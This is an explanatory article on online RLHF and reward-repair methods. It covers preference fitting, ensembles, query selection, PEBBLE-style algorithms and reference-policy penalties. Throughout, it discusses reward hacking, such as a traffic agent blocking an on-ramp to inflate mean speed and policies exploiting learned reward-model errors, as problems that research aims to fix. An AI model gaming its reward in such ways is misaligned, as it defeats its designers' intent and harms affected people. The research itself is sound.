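# Online RLHF as a Baseline for Learning and Repairing Reward Functions

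## The idea of online RLHF and the terms it uses

Online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF) is a method for training an agent when nobody can specify its goal exactly. People compare pairs of the agent's behaviours and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour, to those preferences, and the agent trains to increase its score. "Online" means that people keep making comparisons while the agent trains, so they judge its current behaviour as well as its early behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots, and other researchers later applied it to language models. Researchers also use online RLHF as a baseline, to test whether a new way of learning or correcting a reward function beats it or matches it with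 fewer human judgements.

### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat set to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random can learn, over many episodes, the policy "on below 70, off otherwise".

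A trajectory, written $\tau$, is a whole episode of states and actions, and a segment is a short clip of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy usually produces many different trajectories, because its choices and the environment both involve chance. An RL algorithm therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected return, written $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $r$.

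Language models fit a simplified version of the same scheme. As Lambert explains, the state is a prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode then ends. The policy is the model. Since the model usually receives one reward for the whole response, there is normally no discounting.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The thermostat's reward takes one line to write. Christiano and colleagues give harder examples, such as a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. In practice, people write a simpler reward that seems to favor the same behavior.

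Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a simulated task in which an RL agent controls a fleet of autonomous cars on a highway. The designer wants traffic to flow well, and mean vehicle speed seems like a reasonable measure of that. But merging traffic slows a highway down, so an agent that maximizes mean speed can park its cars across the on-ramp to keep other cars from getting on. Mean speed is then high even though the drivers on the ramp are stuck.

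Mean speed is here a proxy reward function, a stand-in that the agent actually optimizes. The ground-truth reward function is the one that expresses what the designer really wants, and the agent never sees it. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the ground truth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also give a test for a faulty proxy. Take the policy that is best under the proxy $\hat r$ and the policy that is best under the ground truth $r$, and score both by the ground truth. The proxy is misspecified if its own best policy earns less:

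$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_{r})$$

A proxy passes the test if it leads to the right policy, even if its rewards are wrong for thousands of transitions. It can also fail badly because the rewards for only a handful of transitions are wrong, which is why repairing a proxy may take less work than learning a reward function from scratch.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three types of proxy error from an earlier taxonomy. In a misweighting error, the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it captures the wrong concept, such as speed instead of flow. In a scope error, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial proxy, even a carefully designed one, has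 exploits. The theorem makes an exception for a proxy that ranks all policies just as the ground truth does, and it assumes that the agent could adopt any policy. It therefore shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it.

The usual remedy is for a designer to write a proxy reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that this eventually works but is slow and ad hoc, and depends on RL expertise that many domain experts lack. Human preferences can help automate this process, by either replacing or correcting the hand-written reward.

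### From comparisons to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because they found that in some domains this was easier than giving a clip an absolute score, and just as useful for learning. They also rejected having a person give every reward directly, since RL can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward function fitted to human judgments of a small part of that experience can score all of it.

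A comparison carries no information about how much better the winner was, so the fitting step needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_1)}}{e^{r(\tau_1)} + e^{r(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

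Chess ratings rest on the same idea, as Christiano and colleagues note: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. To fit a reward function $\hat r$, the program computes these probabilities from $\hat r$ and minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when $\hat r$ gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)} \Big[(1-\mu)\log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\Big]$$

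The label $\mu$ is 0 if the person preferred the first trajectory, 1 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the current reward function gives two trajectories totals of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person chooses the first and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if they choose the second. The second choice also produces a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference has the same magnitude as the probability the model gave the rejected trajectory. That probability is 0.27 if the person chooses the first trajectory and 0.73 if they choose the second, so the slope is nearly three times as steep for the second choice.

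In this model, the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Each label also applies to whole trajectories. An episode in the traffic task lasts 300 steps, and a single label doesn't show which steps made the losing trajectory worse. Many reward functions will therefore fit the same labels equally well but disagree about behaviour that nobody compared.

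A learned reward function is therefore also a proxy, and an agent can hack it just as it can hack mean speed. As training changes the policy, the agent reaches states that no labelled example covers, where the fitted reward may be badly wrong. Online RLHF addresses this by adding labels on the new behaviour.

### The reference policy

Many methods also rely on a reference policy, a policy available before training starts. For a language model, this is normally the model before RL. In the traffic task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built one by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to imitate demonstrations. The demonstrations were a few examples of human driving.

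Some methods use it as an anchor. They subtract a divergence penalty from the reward, a cost for behaving differently from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For language models the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference; a smaller one gives it more room to chase reward, including reward that the fitted function hands out by mistake. The anchor can stay put while everything else moves. In the online procedure that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses, each new policy stays tied to the original reference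 policy, however many rounds of training have gone by.

The other use of the reference policy is as a source of comparisons. Choosing between a blocked on-ramp and ordinary human driving is easy, and the label bears directly on the behaviour that needs correcting. The reference policy can be weaker here than when it serves as an anchor. An anchor keeps the agent close to the reference policy's behaviour, so it is only as good as that behaviour, whereas a mediocre policy can still provide a useful contrast.

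### Three meanings of "online"

Papers use "online" in at least three senses, and two of them can give the same training run opposite names, as with OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe. By Lambert's account, its developers trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then ran RL on about 31,000 prompts, with the language model writing new responses and the reward model scoring them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) classes this work as offline RLHF because annotators supply their rankings before the RL begins. Lambert uses "online" for RL-based methods in general because the current model generates the responses used to train it. The two uses are compatible, since the first depends on when the rankings are collected and the second on where the responses come from.

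Mukherjee and colleagues use "online" to mean that labels are collected during training, as annotators keep comparing new behaviour. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one round for a language model. The algorithm samples a prompt and draws two answers from the current policy, and an annotator picks the better one. The algorithm then adds the result to the dataset, refits the reward on all the data so far, and updates the policy. Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of preferences gathered before policy training. A simple way to tell the two apart is to check whether the fitted reward influences which comparisons are collected next, since it has no such influence in the offline case.

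Lambert's sense of "online" concerns the policy's behaviour. The policy keeps producing new samples, but a fixed reward model scores them without human review. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes the weakness of this arrangement. RL shifts what the model writes, the reward model becomes less accurate on the new text, and the policy comes to exploit the reward model's errors. One remedy is to collect new human labels on the current policy's output. The paper instead proposes retraining the reward model on samples from the policy without collecting more labels. This method falls between the two senses, because the reward changes during training but no new human judgement is added.

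In a third usage, "online" means that learning continues after release. The software company Cursor uses "online RL" for its code-suggestion model Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect users' reactions for the next step. In its simplified account, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. This method uses human feedback, but despite its name it differs from online RLHF because nobody compares two options and the reward is a hand-written formula. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts all training on human annotations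 or in simulated environments as offline because it happens before deployment, which would make even the 2017 experiments offline.

"On-policy" and "online" are separate terms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the trajectories come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as human demonstrations or another model. In the RL literature they draw on, learning is online if fresh interaction continues during training and offline if the dataset is fixed. Usage is looser in work on language models, where Lambert notes that "on-policy" can include responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

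Below, "online RLHF" means learning a reward function from new preferences about the current policy's behaviour, collected while that policy trains. Studies that use one of the other senses are identified as such.

### Baselines and the choices that separate methods

A baseline is an established method that researchers run on the same tasks as a new one to compare their scores. A high return after a few hundred comparisons is weak evidence for a new method if online RLHF reaches the same return with the same number. Experimenters can measure this in simulators because they have a ground-truth reward function, which they hide from the learner. They use it to score the finished policies and often also to generate synthetic labels, which are preferences produced by a program instead of people. They can also train an agent directly on the ground truth, which gives a rough upper bound on performance.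 Christiano and colleagues included such a run and aimed to come close to its performance with far less information.

A baseline should also be strong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let their version of online RLHF, the Online-RLHF baseline, use the reference policy for its initial exploration data, an advantage the original method did not have. They compare it with their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to a hand-written proxy from comparisons with the reference policy. They also test Residual Reward Modeling (RRM), which learns a correction with the ordinary loss and ordinary online queries. Their remaining baselines combine the same few choices. Three of the names refer to a "state constraint", a divergence penalty that can compare the states two policies visit as well as the actions they take. The "PPO" in State-Constrained-PPO is a standard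 RL algorithm.

| Method | Starting reward | New labels during training | Behaviour compared | Divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline preference learning | From scratch | No | A fixed collection | Common in language models |
| Online-RLHF baseline | From scratch | Yes | Pairs with the most uncertain prediction; reference policy supplies initial data | No |
| Online-State-Constraint | From scratch | Yes | Current policy against reference policy | Yes |
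| State-Constrained-PPO | Proxy, unchanged | No | None | Yes |
| RRM | Proxy plus correction | Yes | Current policy, pairs with the most uncertain prediction | No |
| RRM + State-Constraint | Proxy plus correction | Yes | Current policy against reference policy | Yes |
| PBRR | Proxy plus correction | Yes | Current policy against reference policy | No |

The most informative comparisons are between rows that differ in a single column. For example, Online-State-Constraint and RRM + State-Constraint differ only in whether the reward starts from scratch or from the proxy, so a gap between them is evidence about the value of the proxy. PBRR and the Online-RLHF baseline differ in their starting reward, in the behaviour they compare, and in their loss, since PBRR replaces the ordinary preference loss with its own. The table omits this last difference. If PBRR performs better, we cannot tell from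 that result alone which of the three differences was responsible.

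## How the online training loop works

Online RLHF trains a policy and learns its reward function at the same time. Christiano and colleagues split this work into three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The current reward model, a neural network, scores each step, and a standard RL algorithm updates the policy to raise its total score.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as short video clips. The person picks the better one.
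3. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The first process sends trajectories to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends new reward parameters back to the first. Refitting the reward model changes the policy, which then produces the next clips for people to judge.

The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another to finish. An Atari run of 50 million timesteps took about a day, or nearly 600 timesteps a second, while contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. An agent that paused for each answer would lose about 2,000 timesteps per query. Because the agent does not pause, the reward model always lags slightly behind the behaviour it scores.

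### What the labeller sees

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. In the simulated robotics tasks, clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 timesteps depending on the task.

This length is a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip. Above a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and they chose the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame. Single frames did much worse in the robotics tests and would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. Short clips also make it easier to tell which behaviour led to the label, since a 1.5-second robotics clip covers at most 60 steps, compared with 300 in a traffic episode.

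The labeller can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". The two clips usually start from different states, because the method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment to a chosen state. One Atari clip might show an agent with three lives left and the other an agent with one. The instructions therefore told contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

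The experimenters also removed other sources of information about the goal. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the task even if it never sees a reward. The experimenters replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons, and blacked out the score display in the Atari games.

### Fitting the reward model

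The main robotics runs used 700 comparisons, few enough for a neural network to memorize, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three. Each model trains on its own bootstrap sample, which for 700 comparisons means 700 random draws with replacement. Some comparisons appear several times in a sample and others not at all, so the models learn slightly different reward functions. Averaging their predictions reduces the effect of individual errors, and the differences between the predictions give a rough measure of uncertainty.

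For each member, the program holds out a fraction 1/e of the data as a validation set, about 37%, which is also the share that a large bootstrap sample misses on average. It then adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out data 10% to 50% above the loss on the training data. A bigger gap would suggest that the member is memorizing its labels, while a smaller gap would suggest that the penalty is too strong for the member to learn much from them.

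Rewards also need normalizing because comparisons don't determine their absolute level, and their scale affects the size of the RL algorithm's steps. The program normalizes each member separately before averaging, so that no member dominates because of its larger scale. It then shifts and scales the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

The last adjustment allows for human error. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

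$$P'(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = 0.9\,P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + 0.05$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two segments. Suppose the reward model puts one clip 10 points above the other and the person picks the lower one. Without the adjustment, the predicted chance of that answer is 0.000045 and the loss is 10. With it, the chance is about 0.05 and the loss is 3. The slope of the loss falls even more, from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so one slip of the finger hardly moves the reward function.

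Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, combine an ensemble by giving more weight to members that are more confident about a particular input, rather than taking a plain average. They designed this method for labels from many inconsistent annotators, which can make a learned reward fluctuate badly during training.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

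People can judge only a tiny part of the agent's experience, so which pairs of clips they compare might matter a lot. The 2017 program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first clip, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble.

If the three ensemble members predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for another, both sets average 0.5, but the variance of the first is 64 times as large. For the second pair, all three predictions are that the clips are about equally good, so a person's answer will be close to a coin toss and will teach the model little. For the first pair, at least one member must be badly wrong, and the answer is evidence about which one. A rule based only on the average would treat the two pairs alike,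 even though only the first is worth asking about.

The rule makes sense for improving the reward model, but it did not reliably produce better agents. In tests with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random. They called it a crude approximation to the expected value of information, which is how much the agent would improve, on average, from learning the answer to a query. Variance instead measures how unsure the reward model is. For example, an ensemble may disagree strongly about two ways of falling over long after the agent has stopped falling over.

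### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Each time the program refits the reward model, behaviour that previously earned a high score may earn a low one. RL researchers call such a reward non-stationary. Most RL algorithms assume a fixed reward, and they can go wrong if they keep learning from out-of-date scores.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using policy-gradient methods, which estimate from sampled trajectories how to shift the policy's action probabilities towards higher reward. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for robotics. Both algorithms are on-policy and discard each batch of trajectories after training on it, so they do not reuse old scores. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough if the reward changes after the policy has settled. Christiano and colleagues therefore added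 an entropy bonus to TRPO, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random.

The timing of labels matters for the same reason. A policy that trains on a bad early reward model may learn habits that it never loses, so the program asks for many labels before training starts. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons (175 out of 700) showed the behaviour of an untrained, randomly initialized policy. In the Atari games, the first 500 of 5,500 did, and the reward model made 200 passes over its data before RL began. After that, the labelling rate falls with the number of frames $T$:

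$$\text{rate}(T) \propto \frac{T_0}{T + T_0}$$

with $T_0$ equal to 2 million frames for robotics and 5 million for Atari. An Atari run thus gets labels at half its initial rate after 5 million frames and at a tenth of it after 45 million. The rate never reaches zero, because the policy keeps finding new behaviour that the reward model must learn to score. To stop old labels from swamping new ones, the Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000.

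There is little evidence that this falling schedule is better than a constant one. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark study with synthetic labels, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, constant and rising labelling rates with the same total number of labels. The choice made no big difference in most environments. They ran this test on PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 algorithm. PEBBLE explores before it requests any labels, so its early queries may already be better than those of a random policy. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a dynamic schedule for its own method, which learns from ratings of single trajectories, but its baselines, including PEBBLE, did worse with that schedule than with a uniform one.

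With 700 labels, the 2017 loop nearly matched RL on the true reward across the robotics tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels it slightly outperformed it, perhaps because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. On Atari, the agent came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 synthetic labels but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Performance was poor when all the labels came from the start of training.

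### Reusing old experience

Most later changes to the loop aim to reduce the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues thought such savings already brought diminishing returns. They estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25. But that calculation assumes unskilled labellers and a fast simulator, and it looks much less favourable if labels must come from experts or the agent is a physical robot.

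On-policy training discards each trajectory after use, which makes it safe under a changing reward but wasteful. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced it with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. SAC uses these samples to learn a Q-function, which estimates the future return from taking a given action in a given state.

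Each stored step keeps the reward it received at the time, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave a robot's forward lunge a score of 0.8, and later comparisons lower that to -0.3 because lunges end in falls. The buffer still holds the 0.8, and the Q-function would keep learning from it. PEBBLE solves this by relabelling, which means rescoring the whole buffer every time the reward model changes. This needs more computation but no new labels. Relabelling significantly improved performance with 1,400 queries on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk.

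PEBBLE's other addition comes before the first query. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person who compares two clips of twitching has little to go on. So PEBBLE first trains the policy for about 10,000 steps without any human input, on a reward for visiting unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s_t$ among the states in the buffer. The reward is high when the agent is far from any state it has seen. By the time people start judging, the agent has produced a wide range of behaviour for them to compare. The policy can also learn from that early experience once the program has relabelled it.

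In tests with synthetic labels on three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method using the on-policy algorithm PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. Exploration before labelling also helped the reimplementation on two of the three tasks, so its benefit does not depend on using SAC.

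### Using the ensemble and the unlabelled data

The 2017 loop uses disagreement in the ensemble to choose questions. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it to choose where the agent goes. Their method, RUNE, adds an exploration bonus to PEBBLE's learned reward:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

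The first term is the average of the members' rewards for a step, and the second is their standard deviation. A high standard deviation suggests the labels contain little information about that kind of step. The bonus encourages the agent to take such steps, and the resulting clips can then go to a labeller. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and decays during training, so the agent eventually maximises only the learned reward. At a decay rate $\rho$ of 0.0001, the middle of the three values Liang and colleagues tried, the weight halves about every 7,000 steps.

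On simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from Meta-World, RUNE raised the final success rate with 500 queries from 0.80 to 1.00 at closing a door and from 0.86 to 0.99 at closing a window. These are averages over only five runs, and some are very noisy. At unlocking a door with 2,500 queries, for instance, the rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.40.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) changed the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model scores each state and action without information about what happens next, but the researchers argue that people probably care about outcomes. Their method, REED, first trains part of the reward network to predict an encoding of the next state from the current state and action. This requires no labels, so it can use every step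 in the buffer. A linear layer on top then learns the preferences. Because the network learns from unlabeled data which actions lead to similar results, the labels only have to teach it which results are better.

Metcalf and colleagues compared PEBBLE, RUNE and REED over ten runs with perfect synthetic labels. The figures below give the return as a fraction of what SAC earned on the true reward, averaged over training, so they reflect both learning speed and the final result. The table shows the more robust of REED's two variants.

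| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE + RUNE | PEBBLE + REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
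| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

RUNE's advantage mostly disappears here. Apart from a large gain on Quadruped-walk with 500 labels, it scores close to PEBBLE or below it, and both average 0.46. Liang and colleagues had reported that RUNE raised final success on Sweep Into from 0.8 to 1.0 with 10,000 queries. The results use different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect the bonus to help reliably.

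REED does better, averaging 0.64. Metcalf and colleagues say that on the three locomotion tasks it needs only 50 labels to match existing methods with 500. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, though the reduction in labels is still large. With the better variant chosen for each task, REED with 50 labels scores higher than PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped-walk (0.65 against 0.56) but lower on Walker-walk (0.66 against 0.74) and Cheetah-run (0.70 against 0.86).

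The gains are smaller on the two Meta-World tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, where successive observations are very similar. The other REED variant often collapsed on these tasks, learning to give every state the same encoding, which makes the next encoding trivial to predict but gives the reward model no information.

### Queries that fit the current policy

PEBBLE draws its queries from a replay buffer that goes back to the start of training, so a query may show behaviour that the agent stopped producing long ago. The 2017 program does not have this problem because it takes its clips from trajectories that the policy has just produced.

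This may explain some puzzling results about query selection. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned Quadruped-walk better when it chose pairs by uncertainty than when it chose them at random, but saw no gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. The *B-Pref* benchmark gave a similar result for Quadruped. It also tested spreading queries across as many kinds of behaviour as possible, which did no better than random choice. Choosing uncertain pairs worked better on Quadruped even though the synthetic labeller marked more of them as ties.

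In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained PEBBLE to move a point across a square to a goal, and plotted the segments selected for comparison against the places the current policy was visiting. Under both random and disagreement-based selection, most of the segments lay outside the area the policy was visiting. Answers about those segments might have improved the reward model overall, but they were little help with the agent's next steps.

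Hu and colleagues' remedy, QPA, draws pairs at random from recent trajectories only, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's training data from those trajectories, so that the Q-function is most accurate where the reward model has fresh labels. It then cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs that keep the same label. QPA uses a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty, yet it clearly beat PEBBLE on all six locomotion tasks they tested.

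QPA changes three things at once, so Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time to separate their effects. They found that recent queries helped, but the full benefit also needed the change to the training data. In another test, they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer again, and performance fell.

A reward model trained this way is accurate mainly for behavior close to the current policy's, so it needs new labels throughout training. On some of the harder tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the labels ended.

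### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work keeps PEBBLE's loop and replaces individual parts. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, gets its feedback from large pretrained models but uses PEBBLE's exploration phase and relabelling, along with disagreement-based queries, for every method it compares.

Several new selection rules consider whether a person can answer the question, because a pair of clips can be highly informative in theory but look identical to the labeller. *DAPPER* (2025) trains a separate model on the pairs that people could not tell apart and uses it to favour pairs they probably can. It also trains a new policy from scratch after each reward update, so that the clips come from policies that behave differently. In a legged-robot simulator, it needed fewer queries than earlier methods. *SENIOR* (2025) picks segments whose motion is clearly different and steers exploration towards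 the kinds of states that people have preferred. Its tests covered six simulated manipulation tasks and four on real robots.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot queries a person who has already tried to teach it. The robot identifies which features of the task the teaching covered poorly and focuses its queries on those. Each query comes with an explanation of what to look for. In simulation, the targeted queries beat a standard active-learning baseline by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, targeting and explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more.

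Other methods try to give the program better behaviour to choose from. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies to make the clips more varied, and tests this in navigation tasks with as few as 4 to 20 queries. *UBP2* (2026) plans with ensembles for the reward, the environment's dynamics and long-run value, and seeks trajectories that look either good or uncertain. Its queries favour segments with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, which avoids using labels on obviously bad behaviour. *UBP2* succeeded earlier than its baselines on most tasks.

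Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose a whole batch of queries together, using statistical methods from experimental design. Picking pairs one by one can produce ten versions of the same question, whereas a good batch covers different areas where the model is uncertain. Several people can also label a batch in parallel.

Choosing queries by disagreement is still unreliable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared it with random choice on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets. On two of the tasks, the paper's own method did much worse with disagreement-based queries, enough to make random choice look better overall. A mismatch with a changing policy could not have caused this, because the queries came from stored behaviour.

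There is less reason to select queries carefully when labels are automatic and easy to obtain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human labeller on Meta-World tasks with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Its pairwise baselines draw two frames at random and prompt the model to choose the better one, using one or two model calls per query.

Claims about label efficiency also depend on what a paper counts as one label. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* gives its ratings method and its comparison-based baselines the same number of labels, counting each rating or comparison as one. A comparison involves two trajectories, so a person would have to watch twice as many trajectories to label for the baselines.

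## How reward repair methods work

Online RLHF learns everything about a task from comparisons, including things a designer could have written down in a few lines. A designer who has a proxy reward function can start from that instead, but has to deal with its errors. Some methods do this without new labels. Others collect comparisons throughout training, as online RLHF does, and use them to correct the proxy.

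### Keeping the policy near a reference policy

The simplest method leaves the proxy alone and restricts the agent. The agent maximizes

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \beta\, F(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $F$ is some measure of how far the policy's behaviour diverges from that of the reference policy. The KL penalty used for language models is one example.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why this can work. Designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, for example, a high mean speed goes with short commutes. The paper therefore defines a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation $\rho$ with the ground truth is positive over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The proxy and the ground truth can differ by any amount elsewhere. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation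 doesn't show whether the proxy is accurate for an agent that does.

By their definition, an agent is reward hacking if it optimizes such a proxy and ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy. They prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference:

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

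Here $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 4, the last term is 1.2, so the proxy return must rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a smaller penalty.

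The bound depends on which states the policy reaches, whereas the usual penalty for language models compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same state. This matters in long tasks, where small differences in action can add up. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, for example, an agent gives insulin to a patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of treatment. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A state-based penalty detects this because it compares glucose levels.

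The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, because the response doesn't affect any later state. They differ for a multi-turn agent whose actions change what it sees next.

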